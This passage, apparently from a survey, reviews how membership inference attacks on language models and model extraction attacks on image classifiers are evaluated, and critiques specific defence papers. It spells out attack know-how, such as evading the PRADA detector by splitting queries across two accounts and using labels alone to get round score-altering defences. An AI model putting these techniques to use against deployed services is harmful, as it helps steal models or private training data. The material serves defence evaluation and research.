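Ted, a privacy consultant and blogger, suggests in *Paper highlight* that designers test their own defences with weak attacks because building a stronger one takes extra work and can only make the defence look worse and the paper harder to publish. Ted offers this as a personal view, without data, but it fits the history of MemGuard, whose designers could have found the problem by running the gap attack.

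## Testing membership inference on language models

During pretraining, a language model learns from an enormous amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers often follow this with fine-tuning, which continues the training on a smaller, more specialised collection.

The method used to test membership inference on classifiers works badly for pretraining data. It requires dozens of shadow models, and few research groups can afford to pretrain even one large language model. Developers usually train on each document only about once, so the model has little chance to memorise an ordinary one. Many developers also keep their training data secret, so outside testers have no reliable list of members or set of non-members from the same sources.

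### Attacks without shadow models

Most attacks on pretrained models start from the model's loss on a text, which is the average of −log *p* over the text's tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token. Some texts are easier to predict than others, so several attacks adjust the loss. One divides it by the text's compressed size, and another subtracts the average loss on slightly altered copies of the text. The reference attack subtracts the loss of another, ready-made language model on the same text.

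*Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) introduced Min-K% Prob, which averages the loss over only the tokens with the lowest probabilities. Suppose a text has eight tokens with a probability of 0.5 and two rare names with a probability of 0.01. If training on the text raised the probability of each name to 0.1, the average loss over all ten tokens would fall from about 1.5 to about 1.0, while the average over the two names alone would fall from 4.6 to 2.3.

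### Test sets split by date

The same paper introduced WikiMIA, a test set for models whose training data are secret. Its members are Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017, and its non-members are pages from 2023 onwards. A tester can use it on any model trained on Wikipedia between those dates. Min-K% Prob's AUC on WikiMIA was 7.4% higher than the best earlier attack's. The set is small. *Probing Language Models for Pre-training Data Detection* (2024) uses a subset of 776 samples of at most 32 tokens each.

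The members and non-members also differ in period and topic, so an attacker may be able to tell them apart without the model. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) tested this with "blind" attacks that never query a model. One attack looked for dates in each text and guessed "member" if they were all before 2023. At an FPR of 5%, it identified 52.3% of members, compared with 43.2% for the best published attack. Another attack used a classifier that considers only which words a text contains. After training on 80% of the texts, it identified 94.7% of the members among the rest.

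Das and colleagues beat the best published result on all eight test sets they examined.

| Test set | Metric | Best published attack | Blind attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv papers, all earlier months against one month | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% |
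| arXiv papers, one month against the next | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI (image captions) | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Project Gutenberg books | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |

Researchers had tried to match the two groups in some of these sets. For Project Gutenberg, they chose members and non-members first published in the same decades. But the website had added the non-members later, after changing the format of its prefaces and the endings of its links from ".htm" to ".html". For LAION-MI, they machine-translated the non-members' captions into English, which removed the stray foreign characters that some members' captions still contained.

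The comparison shows that high scores on these sets are not evidence of leakage. It does not rule out that the published attacks get some signal from the models, because three of the eight margins are below one percentage point and the blind classifiers were trained on labelled members and non-members, which many ordinary attacks do not need.

This flaw can also make an effective defence appear to fail. Even if a defence stops a model from memorising any individual text, the loss attack could still succeed on WikiMIA, because a model trained before 2023 will probably find older events easier to predict. Das and colleagues point to a study that relied on test sets with this flaw to assess whether watermarking hinders membership inference.

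They recommend testing on models whose developers split the data at random, such as those trained on the Pile, a public text collection with an official test set. If the developers filtered the training text, the tester should filter the non-members in the same way. However, WikiMIA is still used. *Gap-K%* (2026) evaluates a new attack using both WikiMIA and MIMIR, which uses the Pile's random split, and calls them "representative benchmarks".

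### Near-chance results on held-out text

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan, Suri and colleagues created the MIMIR benchmark by drawing 1,000 members from the Pile's training set and 1,000 non-members from its test set for each of seven sources, including Wikipedia, scientific papers and computer code. They ran the five attacks described above on Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile, with up to 12 billion parameters.

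No attack reached an AUC of 0.6, except on code from GitHub. The best attack against the largest model had an AUC of 0.558 on the Pile as a whole and 0.690 on GitHub.

Duan and colleagues then showed how much the choice of non-members affects the result. On Wikipedia, the reference attack's AUC rose from 0.579 to 0.796 when they replaced the held-out articles with ones created from August 2023 onwards (the Temporal Wiki set in the table). Even without a change of date, choosing non-members that shared few phrases with the training data raised the AUC to 0.677. On GitHub, the same selection raised the best attack's AUC from 0.690 to 0.908.

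They attribute the low scores partly to the models being trained on so much text, and only about once. In a separate set of models that had all processed 55 billion tokens, some had trained on fresh text throughout and others had gone through a smaller collection up to 14 times. The attacks worked better the more often the text was repeated.

Another reason is that new documents repeat phrases from the training data. About a third of the seven-word sequences in the held-out Wikipedia articles also appeared there. Overlap cannot be the whole explanation, since GitHub had the most, 77%, and also the highest AUC.

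The overlap also makes it unclear what a membership test should count as a leak. If a company's confidential memo mentions a "product launch in Q2, 2025", a reworded version reveals the same secret. Duan and colleagues replaced 5% of the tokens in members with similar ones and ran the reference attack at a threshold that flagged 10% of true non-members. The attack flagged only 8.2% of the altered Wikipedia texts and 4.0% of the altered scientific papers. A defence can therefore pass a test of exact membership while the model still reveals what a document said.

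### Thousands of reference models

These near-chance results could mean either that the models leaked little or that the attacks were weak. To find out which, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran LiRA, the strong shadow-model attack on classifiers, against language models in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*. This took a great deal of compute. They trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, each on a random half of a collection of web text. Their largest experiment used about 100 million texts.

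Most of the attacks used 128 reference models. In the table, "once" means one pass through a dataset with 20 tokens per model parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently.

| Parameters | Passes through the data | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | Once | 0.592 |
| 85 million | Once | 0.699 |
| 140 million | Once | 0.678 |
| 302 million | Once | 0.689 |
| 489 million | Once | 0.547 |
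| 604 million | Once | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | Once | 0.553 |
| 44 million | Once | 0.620 |
| 44 million | Twice, with half the data | 0.744 |
| 140 million | Ten times | 0.797 |

LiRA clearly beat guessing, and because the split was random, differences in date or topic cannot explain its success. But its AUC stayed below 0.7 for every model trained in the usual way. More reference models would hardly have helped, since doubling them from 256 to 512 improved the AUC by only 0.2%. Repeating the training data mattered much more. The two models with 44 million parameters processed the same number of tokens, but the one trained twice on half as much data was much easier to attack.

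Hayes and colleagues describe their results as an upper limit on what weaker attacks could achieve in this setting. That is a reasonable practical guide, but nobody has proved that LiRA is the best possible attack. Their largest model is also far smaller than leading commercial ones, and the scores vary too erratically with model size to predict results for larger models. The AUC may also hide a few very exposed texts.

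Even LiRA's most confident guesses were often wrong. Of the 1,000 texts it ranked as most likely to be in the 140-million-parameter model's training data, 713 were. Half of the candidates in this test were members. If only a tenth had been, about 22% of the texts above the same threshold would have been members.

Individual guesses also depended on chance. Hayes and colleagues trained 127 copies of the 302-million-parameter model on the same set of about 500,000 texts, changing only the random seed that determined the order of the texts. The AUC was stable at about 0.75. But at an FPR of 0.1%, about 15% of the correct "member" guesses were for texts on which the attack's guesses across the 127 copies were split as evenly as coin tosses. Hayes and colleagues consider such guesses unreliable even when they are right.

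However, some of this variation may reflect real differences in exposure. Texts used late in training tend to be easier to identify, and the seed determines which texts those are.

### Interference and confounding

*Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld et al., 2026) explains what goes wrong in tests that use less compute by comparing them to medical trials. The treatment is adding a record to the training data, and the outcome is the record's membership score. Training many models, each with or without a randomly chosen record, is like running a randomised trial and gives an unbiased estimate of the treatment's effect.

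A tester who can do only one training run can still include a random half of the test records in the training data. The records then interfere with each other. For example, if two press releases are nearly identical and only one is in the training data, the model will also predict the other one well, so the other will look like a member. Even and colleagues prove that the loss attack's measured success still approaches the right value as the test grows, provided that no single record has much influence on the model's losses. This condition holds for some simple models, but not for neural networks in general.

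A test on a finished model, such as one with WikiMIA, has the same interference and adds confounding. It resembles a comparison between patients who chose a drug and patients who did not, where the groups may have differed from the start. Even and colleagues correct for this by training a classifier to estimate π, the probability that a text with given features is a member. They then give each non-member a weight of π/(1 − π). If *Y* is a text's membership score and *n*₁ is the number of members, the corrected difference between the groups is

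(1/*n*₁) × [sum of *Y* over members − sum of *Y* × π/(1 − π) over non-members].

A non-member that looks 80% likely to be a member gets a weight of 4, and one that looks 20% likely gets a weight of 0.25, so the weighted non-members resemble the members more closely.

To check the method, Even and colleagues fine-tuned a 70-million-parameter Pythia model on titles of White House press statements from the Biden administration. With titles from the second Trump administration as non-members, the loss attack had an AUC above 0.95. The correction reduced the AUC to about 0.6, close to the result with held-out Biden titles.

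The correction works only if the non-members include texts similar to every kind of member. On WikiMIA, the words in a text are almost enough to tell members from non-members, so a few unusual non-members could dominate the result. A non-member that looked 99% likely to be a member would get a weight of 99. Even and colleagues offer versions that cope better with extreme weights, but these also need the groups to overlap. Splitting the texts into members and non-members at random avoids the problem.

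### The call for new benchmarks

Baidoo and Diboo (2026), in *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs*, argue that accuracy and AUC are inadequate for language models and call for a standard benchmark. They want researchers to report several metrics, including the TPR at an FPR of 1% or less, to draw members and non-members from the same period, and to give separate results for pretraining, fine-tuning and other stages. This is sound advice, although much of it repeats earlier recommendations. The paper wrongly describes the data of Hayes and colleagues as assembled after training, when they in fact used random splits.

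Baidoo and Diboo's proposed score, HALOB-MIA, is less convincing. It combines five signs of membership into one number for each text, then averages that number over members and non-members together. In their example, members average about 0.55 and non-members 0.525, which gives about 0.5375 overall if the groups are equal in size. A model on which both groups averaged 0.5375 would receive the same score, even if the attack could not tell members from non-members. Baidoo and Diboo report no experiments with the score.

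### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning removes most of the obstacles to a good test. The owner knows which records were used, can hold back a random sample as non-members, and can often repeat the training. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its letters to patients could write some unusual letters as canaries and run the test that Aerni and colleagues used on image classifiers.

Fine-tuning may also carry more risk, because it often involves several passes through the data. Duan and colleagues note that earlier successful attacks on language models followed more than ten passes, either in fine-tuning or in pretraining a different kind of model. The AUC of about 0.6 on the White House titles is not a good estimate of this risk, because it comes from a plain loss attack on one very small model.

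The tester should also check that the base model did not see the test records in pretraining, because earlier exposure could make non-members look like members. Even and colleagues checked this for their press statements.

### What a defence paper can claim

A test can show that a defence works only if the attack succeeds without it. The loss attack had an AUC of 0.516 on Wikipedia against the largest Pythia model. With 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, the standard error is about 0.013, so a drop to 0.50 would not show that a defence had worked.

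Designers of a pretraining defence could instead train smaller models on a random split, as Hayes and colleagues did, and show that the defence reduces LiRA's success. They could then claim lower average leakage for models of that size trained in that way. They should also compare the defence with the simple alternative of training on each text only once.

They could not claim to have stopped a model from reciting its training data. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked highest and measured how likely the model was to continue each one correctly for 50 tokens. The highest probability was about 0.7%, and they found no correlation between this probability and the attack's success. A test that uses only the model's outputs also would not cover an attacker who can see its internal workings. *Neural Breadcrumbs* (Makhija, Arivazhagan and colleagues, 2026) bases its attack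 on those workings.

Designers of a defence for fine-tuning can make the same claims as for a classifier, including claims about the most exposed records, but they must meet the same standard of evidence. If they could have used shadow models and canaries but ran only the loss attack, a near-chance result is weak evidence that the defence works.

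## What an extraction attacker is assumed to know

An extraction attacker has to find inputs worth sending to the target model, whereas a membership inference attacker starts with a particular record. The threat model therefore has to specify what inputs the extraction attacker can get, what the target returns and how closely the copy has to match the target.

Researchers have studied these questions most on image classifiers. In their review *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk and colleagues found 97 papers on copying a model's behaviour, 47 of them about attacks on image classifiers.

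### Accuracy and fidelity

Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguish two motives. A thief wants a model that does the task well. Someone planning a further attack, such as membership inference, wants a copy that behaves like the target so that they can study it in private. The thief cares about accuracy and the planner about fidelity. For *N* test inputs *x* with correct labels *y*, a target *f* and a substitute *g*,

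accuracy = (number of inputs where *g*(*x*) = *y*) / *N*

fidelity = (number of inputs where *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*)) / *N*.

Suppose the target classifies 70 of 100 test images correctly. One substitute classifies 95 correctly, including the same 70, so its accuracy is 95%. It agrees with the target on those 70 images and on at most the five it gets wrong, so its fidelity is at most 75%. A second substitute gives the same answer as the target on every image, so its fidelity is 100% and its accuracy is 70%.

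Accuracy and fidelity can differ only because of inputs that the target gets wrong, since agreeing with the target is the same as being right whenever the target is right. The gap between the two scores therefore cannot exceed the target's error rate, which is three percentage points for a target that is 97% accurate.

That limit applies only to the test data used for both scores. Jagielski and colleagues measured how often substitutes agreed with a classifier of clothing images when the attacker had the classifier's exact training images. Agreement was 93.4% on ordinary test images, 67.1% on adversarial examples and 60.2% on random noise. Randomness in training, such as the order of the images, was enough to cause the disagreement. A planner who needs a copy that behaves like the target on unusual inputs should therefore measure fidelity on such inputs.

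Readers also have to check which score a paper reports. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) lists "agreement", "similarity" and even "extraction accuracy" among the names for fidelity. Some papers instead report transferability, the share of adversarial examples made for the substitute that also fool the target. Transferability has no standard test. In the 12 papers that the 2025 review compared, the largest permitted alteration to an image ranged from 0.01 to 0.90, and larger alterations generally transfer more easily.

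### What the attacker has and sees

The review sorts the attacker's data into four kinds. For a hospital model that classifies photographs of skin conditions, original data would come from the same source as the training images. Problem-domain data might be skin photographs from another country, and non-problem-domain data could be holiday photos. A data-free attacker has no real images and generates artificial ones.

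*Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) reports that every paper that compared confidence scores with labels alone found that scores produce better substitutes, but the benefit varies widely. With 10,000 queries against CIFAR-10 classifiers, scores raised fidelity from 75.4% to 77.8% for Gong and colleagues, and from 64.2% to 77.3% for Pal and colleagues. With 100,000 queries, Atli and colleagues' substitute was 88.2% accurate when trained on scores and 53.6% when trained on labels.

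Some services also explain their predictions, for example with a map of the pixels that mattered most. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) objects to calling such access "black-box" merely because the parameters stay hidden. If the explanation is a gradient, which shows how the output changes with each input feature, one query reveals the weights of a linear model. Milli and colleagues copied a handwritten-digit classifier to 95% accuracy with 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 label queries. Withholding explanations does not fully prevent such attacks, because attackers can approximate them from the predictions.

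An attacker who knows the target's architecture can use the same one for the substitute model. With or without this knowledge, the attacker may be able to start from a public pretrained model that has already learned to recognise many visual features from a large image collection.

The review distinguishes the query budget from the number of queries an attack needs. The budget is an outside limit that may come from prices or monitoring. Realistic budgets are hard to determine. The review cites a survey of deployed AI systems in which the most common answer was that nobody could query the model, and the second most common was that queries were unlimited. Some systems allowed fewer than 100 queries.

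An attack that makes few queries can also depend on a large amount of data. Jagielski and colleagues' substitute model reached 88.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with only 250 queries, but the attacker had all 50,000 training images without their labels. Training on the 250 queried images alone gave 53.4%.

### Disputes over "original" and "data-free"

Researchers disagree about whether "original data" means only the target's actual training records or any data from the same distribution. The review uses the broader definition, so if the owner trains the target on half of a dataset and the attacker uses the other half, it counts the attacker's data as original. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* would call the attacker's half problem-domain data, which it defines as data from the same or a similar distribution.

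The more important disagreement is over what "data-free" means. The survey defines a data-free attacker as one with no real data at all. The review requires only that the substitute is not trained on real data, so the attacker may use real images to train a generator that produces the queries. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu, 2022) calls its attack data-free although it uses public image collections to reduce the number of queries. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) contrasts such methods with MAZE and DFME, which train a generator from scratch.

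Public image generators make it even harder to separate attackers who have data from those who don't. In *DiMEx*, Thesia and Suthar (2026) assume an attacker who has no data resembling the target's but can use Stable Diffusion, a generator already trained on other people's images. With 2,000 queries, the attacker's substitute agreed with a classifier of house numbers on 52.1% of inputs, which they report as over 16% better than attacks with untrained generators. They attribute the advantage to the untrained generators wasting their first few thousand queries on noise.

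The review's definitions are only suggestions. A tester can avoid the dispute by listing every dataset and pretrained model the attacker uses, including any used to build a generator.

### Which assumptions matter most

*Attackers Can Do Better* tested many of these assumptions together. It trained 180 substitutes against each of three CIFAR-10 classifiers, varying the data, architecture, number of queries and method of choosing queries. The attacker always saw only labels. The table shows the fidelity of ResNet-18 substitutes to a larger target, ResNet-34, with randomly chosen queries.

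| Attacker's images | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 45,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (CIFAR-10) | 82.5% | 91.0% | 93.4% |
| Same problem (CINIC-10) | 71.5% | 84.7% | 89.6% |
| Generated by Stable Diffusion | 66.3% | 73.4% | 77.3% |

An attacker with 1,000 original images made a better copy than one with 45,000 generated images. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) likewise found that access to data from the target's distribution matters more than how the attacker chooses queries.

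Knowing the target's architecture mattered less than many researchers had assumed. With 1,000 original images, a ResNet-18 substitute copied the ResNet-34 target with 82.5% fidelity, compared with 78.7% for a ResNet-34 substitute. With 45,000 images, the two were level. The paper recommends choosing an architecture that suits the attacker's data instead of matching the target's.

Pretraining can matter far more than knowing the target's architecture. The smallest target, SimpleNet, had about a quarter of ResNet-34's parameters. With 1,000 original images, a SimpleNet substitute without pretraining reached 50.4% fidelity to this target, while a ResNet-18 substitute pretrained on ImageNet reached 81.3%. The gap reflects both pretraining and architecture. Even so, an attacker who knew the architecture but had no pretrained model would have done much worse than one who had a pretrained model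 but didn't know the architecture.

Pretraining the target can help or hinder the attacker. Thesia and Suthar cite a finding that classifiers fine-tuned from large general-purpose models are easier to steal, because target and substitute share learned features. The results in *Attackers Can Do Better* suggest that this advantage depends on the attacker also having a suitable pretrained model. In that paper, a SimpleNet substitute trained from scratch on 45,000 generated images reached 68.3% fidelity against a ResNet-34 target also trained from scratch, but 51.0% against a pretrained one.

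The paper also argues that more accurate targets are easier to copy and that a target's accuracy limits the fidelity of its copies. Substitutes learn correct answers much more easily than mistakes. In one test, the substitute reproduced 98.4% of the target's correct answers but only 21.1% of its wrong ones. The substitute's accuracy was 96.7%, compared with the target's 93.6%, and its fidelity was 93.5%.

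The evidence for a strict limit is weak. A ResNet-34 substitute reached 91.95% fidelity against SimpleNet, whose accuracy was 91.76%. In Jagielski and colleagues' test, fidelity was 93.4% for a target with about 90% accuracy. The most accurate of the three targets was also the only pretrained one, a trait it shared with the ResNet substitutes. A SimpleNet substitute trained from scratch on 45,000 original images had slightly lower fidelity against this target than against the less accurate ResNet-34.

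### How many queries a data-free attack needs

Earlier data-free attacks often used millions of queries. *Attackers Can Do Better* reports a fidelity of 78.6% against ResNet-34 with 10,000 queries. The attack used active learning to choose generated images near the substitute's decision boundary. This added about five points with 10,000 queries, but made little consistent difference with 1,000.

This result shows that a low query limit is not enough to rule out a data-free attack, but it does not show that the older attacks' extra queries were wasted. Two earlier label-only attacks reached accuracies of 84.5% and 87.9% with 8 million queries, compared with 78.5% for the new attack, though their targets were more accurate. The new attack also used Stable Diffusion, with prompts that named the target's classes and, for birds, more than 30 specific kinds. An attacker who trains a generator from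 scratch starts with much less information.

The number of queries also determines whether stealing a model saves money. Shafran and colleagues estimate that labelling the CIFAR-10 images would cost about $2,400 at Amazon's prices. If an attacker needs 20 million queries, stealing saves money only when each query costs less than $0.00012. An attacker who queries only 3,000 original images breaks even at $0.80 per query. By the same calculation, the break-even price for 10,000 queries would be $0.24, but the copy in *Attackers Can Do Better* was 15 points less accurate than its target.

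All these experiments used small images in ten classes. The ranking of the assumptions may differ for medical scans, where public generators and pretrained models may be less useful.

### Which attacks can be ranked

Few of the 47 papers stated a threat model, so the review had to infer most of the assumptions. It sorted the attacks into 24 combinations of attacker knowledge, based on four kinds of data, three kinds of output (labels, scores and explanations) and whether the substitute shared the target's architecture. A quarter of the combinations had no papers, and the most studied had at most 11. In that combination, the attacker has unrelated images, sees only labels and uses a different architecture from the target's.

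The review argues that only attacks within the same combination can be fairly ranked. Researchers can compare goals and budgets directly by reporting accuracy, fidelity and the number of queries on the same test data. Differences in knowledge are harder to adjust for, because they change the task. In the table above, fidelity with 45,000 queries ranges from 77.3% to 93.4%, although the training method is the same in every row. If three teams had published those results as separate attacks, a reader might have attributed the difference to the method, when it came entirely from the data.

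Comparing attacks across combinations is still informative when an attack that assumes less knowledge beats one that assumes more, on the same target and with the same budget, because an attacker then has no reason to prefer the second. Even within a combination, a comparison may be unfair because one substitute may have been pretrained and another not. The review left pretraining out of its categories because papers so often don't report it, and 29 of the 47 do not say either way.

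### Stronger attackers for testing defences

Researchers tend to study attackers with little knowledge. An attack that needs only labels and unrelated images is more alarming than one that needs the original data, because it works against services that reveal less. The review recommends developing more attacks that assume strong knowledge, since these better estimate the worst case for a defence. For example, a service that blocks unnatural images might stop an attacker who sends noise but miss one who sends real photographs. The review also recommends more work with problem-domain data, which few papers have studied even though it is possibly the most practical option for attackers of image classifiers.

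No defence can completely stop the strongest attacker. Shafran and colleagues point out that an attacker who sends only inputs from the target's own distribution looks like an ordinary customer, so the owner can mislead the attacker only by giving ordinary customers worse answers too. A worst-case test should therefore measure how much the defence degrades the copy or makes it more expensive to produce, and how much accuracy ordinary customers lose.

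The test also needs a baseline model trained without querying the target, because an attacker with good data could train a decent model anyway. Jagielski and colleagues attacked a classifier trained on a billion private images, using about 130,000 public ImageNet images. The correct label was among the substitute's top five predictions 84.8% of the time. The same model trained on ImageNet's own labels, without queries, scored 83.5%. Against an attacker who already has those labels, even a perfect defence could have lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points.

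## Standard extraction attacks and the classifier defences tested against them

Researchers usually test new defences for image classifiers with attacks from a short list. Most of these attacks date from 2016 to 2020, and each assumes a different attacker.

### The attacks

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) assumes an attacker who sees only the predicted class and starts with very little data, such as ten images of each handwritten digit. The attacker picks an architecture suited to images and repeats three steps.

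1. The attacker asks the target to label every new image in the collection.
2. The attacker trains the substitute on the labelled images.
3. From each image *x*, the attacker makes a new one, *x* + λ × sgn(∂*F*/∂*x*), and adds it to the collection. Here *F* is the substitute's output for the class that the target chose, and λ is a small number.

Step 3 raises or lowers every pixel value by the same small amount, with the direction depending on how that pixel affects the substitute's output. The collection doubles in each round, so 150 images become 9,600 after six rounds. The aim is to locate the target's decision boundaries without making many queries. Papernot and colleagues then used the substitute to create adversarial examples, and a classifier hosted by the company MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of them.

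The method was not designed to produce an accurate copy. *D-ADD* (2025), a defence paper, notes that copies made this way are much less accurate than those from other attacks. Low accuracy for this attack is therefore weak evidence that a defence prevents theft.

Knockoff Nets (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) aims to produce an accurate copy of the target classifier. The attacker has none of the training data and may not know what the classes mean. They send the classifier photographs from a public collection such as ImageNet, receive a full set of confidence scores for each, and train a public pretrained model to give the same scores. A bird classifier that receives a photograph of a bus still divides its confidence among bird species, and thousands of such answers reveal a good deal about how it distinguishes the species.

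In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, Atli and colleagues (2019) used Knockoff Nets successfully against five complex classifiers. But according to the survey *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), the attack performed well only when both the target and the substitute started from pretrained models. *Black-Box Dissector* (2021) reports that Knockoff Nets and similar attacks also produce much less accurate copies when the attacker sees only labels. The threat is therefore realistic for a company that fine-tunes a public model and returns the score for every class. If a tester trains the target from scratch, Knockoff Nets may fail for reasons unrelated to the defence.

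*MAZE* (2020) and *Data-Free Model Extraction* (DFME, 2020) assume an attacker with no images. The attacker trains a generator to produce images that the target and the substitute score differently, then trains the substitute to match the target's scores on them, and repeats both steps. Improving the generator requires knowing how small changes to an image would affect the target's scores. Without the target's parameters, the attacker can only estimate this by altering the image in random directions and querying the target again.

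Even a 32-by-32-pixel colour image contains 3,072 numbers, so good estimates take many queries. *MisGUIDE* (2024) puts the total at about 20 million. A version of MAZE for attackers with a little real data needs 2 to 24 times fewer queries. Later data-free attacks, such as DFMS and DisGUIDE, work with labels alone.

All of these attacks train a substitute, and the randomness in training prevents an exact copy. Jagielski and colleagues therefore developed a way to calculate a network's weights directly. It works on small networks with one hidden layer of units that stay at zero until their input passes a threshold. As the attacker moves along a line of inputs, the network's output changes at a steady rate until one of the units switches on or off. The attacker searches for these switching points and works out each unit's weights from the change in rate.

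The resulting copy agreed with the target on every test input. However, the attack needs very precise scores, and Jagielski and colleagues left scaling it to larger networks as an open problem. The attack is a good worst-case test for a small model that returns unrounded scores, but not for the large image classifiers that most defences protect.

| Attack | Attacker's images | Target's answers | Queries | Goal |
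|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues | A few of the right kind | Labels | Thousands | Adversarial examples |
| Knockoff Nets | Unrelated public photographs | Scores | Tens of thousands | Accurate copy |
| DFME and MAZE | None | Scores | Millions | Accurate copy |
| Jagielski and colleagues, direct method | None | Very precise scores | Depends on the network's size | Exact copy |

### Defences that look for unusual queries

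The defence in *PRADA* (2018) measures how far each of a customer's queries is from the nearest earlier one. For ordinary customers, these distances roughly follow a normal distribution. Papernot and colleagues' attack moves every pixel by the same amount, so many of its images are almost the same distance from an earlier one. PRADA raises an alarm when a statistical test shows that the distances no longer look normally distributed.

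*PRADA* tests its detector on attacks that use synthetic images, including an improved version of Papernot and colleagues' attack. Its results therefore don't cover attackers whose queries are not closely related. *HODA* (2021) reports that PRADA cannot detect attackers who send natural images, as Knockoff Nets does. PRADA also assumes that all of an attacker's queries come from one account. An attacker with two accounts could send each original image from one and its altered copy from the other, and neither account would show the distances between queries that reveal an attack.

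Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, pointed out both weaknesses and proposed judging each query separately. Classifiers tend to be less confident about images unlike their training data. Adaptive Misinformation therefore treats a query as suspicious if the highest score, *y*_max, is below a threshold τ. It returns

*y*′ = (1 − α) × *f*(*x*) + α × *g*(*x*), where α = 1/(1 + e^(ν(*y*_max − τ))).

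Here *f* is the real model and *g* is a second model trained to give wrong answers. Kariyappa and Qureshi set ν to 1,000, so the output changes almost completely from *f*'s answer to *g*'s when the top score falls just below τ. If τ is 0.7, a query with a top score of 0.71 gets *f*'s answer and one with 0.69 gets *g*'s.

The paper tests the defence against Knockoff Nets, with 50,000 queries, and against Papernot and colleagues' attack. For a classifier of 17 kinds of flower, the Knockoff Nets copy was only 14.3% accurate, compared with 63.6% under Prediction Poisoning, a rival defence, at the same target accuracy. But that target accuracy was about 91%, down from 98.2% without a defence. The paper's headline claim that the defence lowers the target's accuracy by less than 0.5% therefore does not apply to its most striking result.

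Every attack in the test used images unlike the target's training data, and Kariyappa and Qureshi state that all existing attacks do so. An attacker with photographs of the same kinds of flower would mostly receive true answers. Kariyappa and Qureshi also considered an attacker who keeps only the answers that look confident. They argued that this would take far more queries and that the service could disguise the difference in confidence, but they did not run the attack.

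### An attack that needs only labels

*Black-Box Dissector* tested both of these rival defences with an attack designed for services that return only the predicted class. Because a label doesn't show which class came second, the attacker uses the substitute to estimate which part of the image produced the label, erases that part and queries the target again. If the label changes, the new label shows which other class the image resembles. The attacker also trains the substitute partly on the substitute's own average predictions for randomly erased copies of other images, which makes it less likely to memorise wrong labels.

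The table shows the accuracy of copies of a CIFAR-10 classifier made with 30,000 queries. Both attacks used only labels.

| Defence and setting | Target | Knockoff Nets copy | Black-Box Dissector copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | 74.4% | 80.5% |
| Adaptive Misinformation, 0.5 | 91.2% | 74.1% | 80.0% |
| Adaptive Misinformation, 0.7 | 89.1% | 73.6% | 78.3% |
| Adaptive Misinformation, 0.9 | 85.1% | 55.0% | 74.4% |
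| Prediction Poisoning, 0.5 | 91.6% | 71.8% | 80.0% |
| Prediction Poisoning, 0.8 | 89.5% | 58.0% | 79.2% |

A tester who ran only Knockoff Nets would conclude that each defence works well at its strongest setting. Against Black-Box Dissector, Adaptive Misinformation at that setting lowered the copy's accuracy by six points, about as much as it lowered accuracy for customers. Prediction Poisoning lowered the copy's accuracy by about one point. If the copy had not been trained on its own predictions, its accuracy would have dropped to 61.8% under the strongest Adaptive Misinformation. Most of the attack's resistance to Adaptive Misinformation therefore came from this training method, which copes with wrong labels.

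### Defences that alter the scores

Prediction Poisoning, another proposal by Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, alters the scores for every query. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022) explains that it looks for the change that turns the attacker's next training step furthest from the direction the true scores would have given.

Suppose the true scores for an image are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the service returns (0.4, 0.35, 0.25), and the attacker's substitute currently gives (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). In standard training, the substitute's raw output for each class moves in proportion to the difference between the score received and the substitute's own score for that class.

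| What the attacker trains on | Scores used | Push on each class |
|---|---|---|
| True scores | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | (+0.2, −0.1, −0.1) |
| Returned scores | (0.4, 0.35, 0.25) | (−0.1, +0.05, +0.05) |
| Top label only | (1, 0, 0) | (+0.5, −0.3, −0.2) |

Training on the returned scores pushes the substitute in the wrong direction. An attacker can avoid this by keeping only the top label, because the defence leaves the same class with the highest score. But they give up the extra information in the true scores, which an undefended service would have provided.

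Training on labels no longer protects the attacker if the defence changes the top class. Prediction Poisoning sometimes changed it at the stronger setting in the CIFAR-10 test, and the accuracy of the Knockoff Nets copy trained on labels fell from 74.4% to 58.0%. The target's accuracy also dropped by about two points.

Orekondy and colleagues tested Prediction Poisoning with both natural and synthetic queries. The defence aims to mislead attackers who train directly on the scores it returns, so a full test also needs attackers who discard those scores or try to repair them. Later designers have still left out such attackers. In *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*, Khaled, Dhaouadi and colleagues (2023) acknowledged that some attacks use only labels, but chose Knockoff Nets, MAZE and DFME because these use the scores, which their defence alters.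 These attacks test whether the defence works as intended, but not whether an attacker could easily avoid it.

### Recovering the true scores

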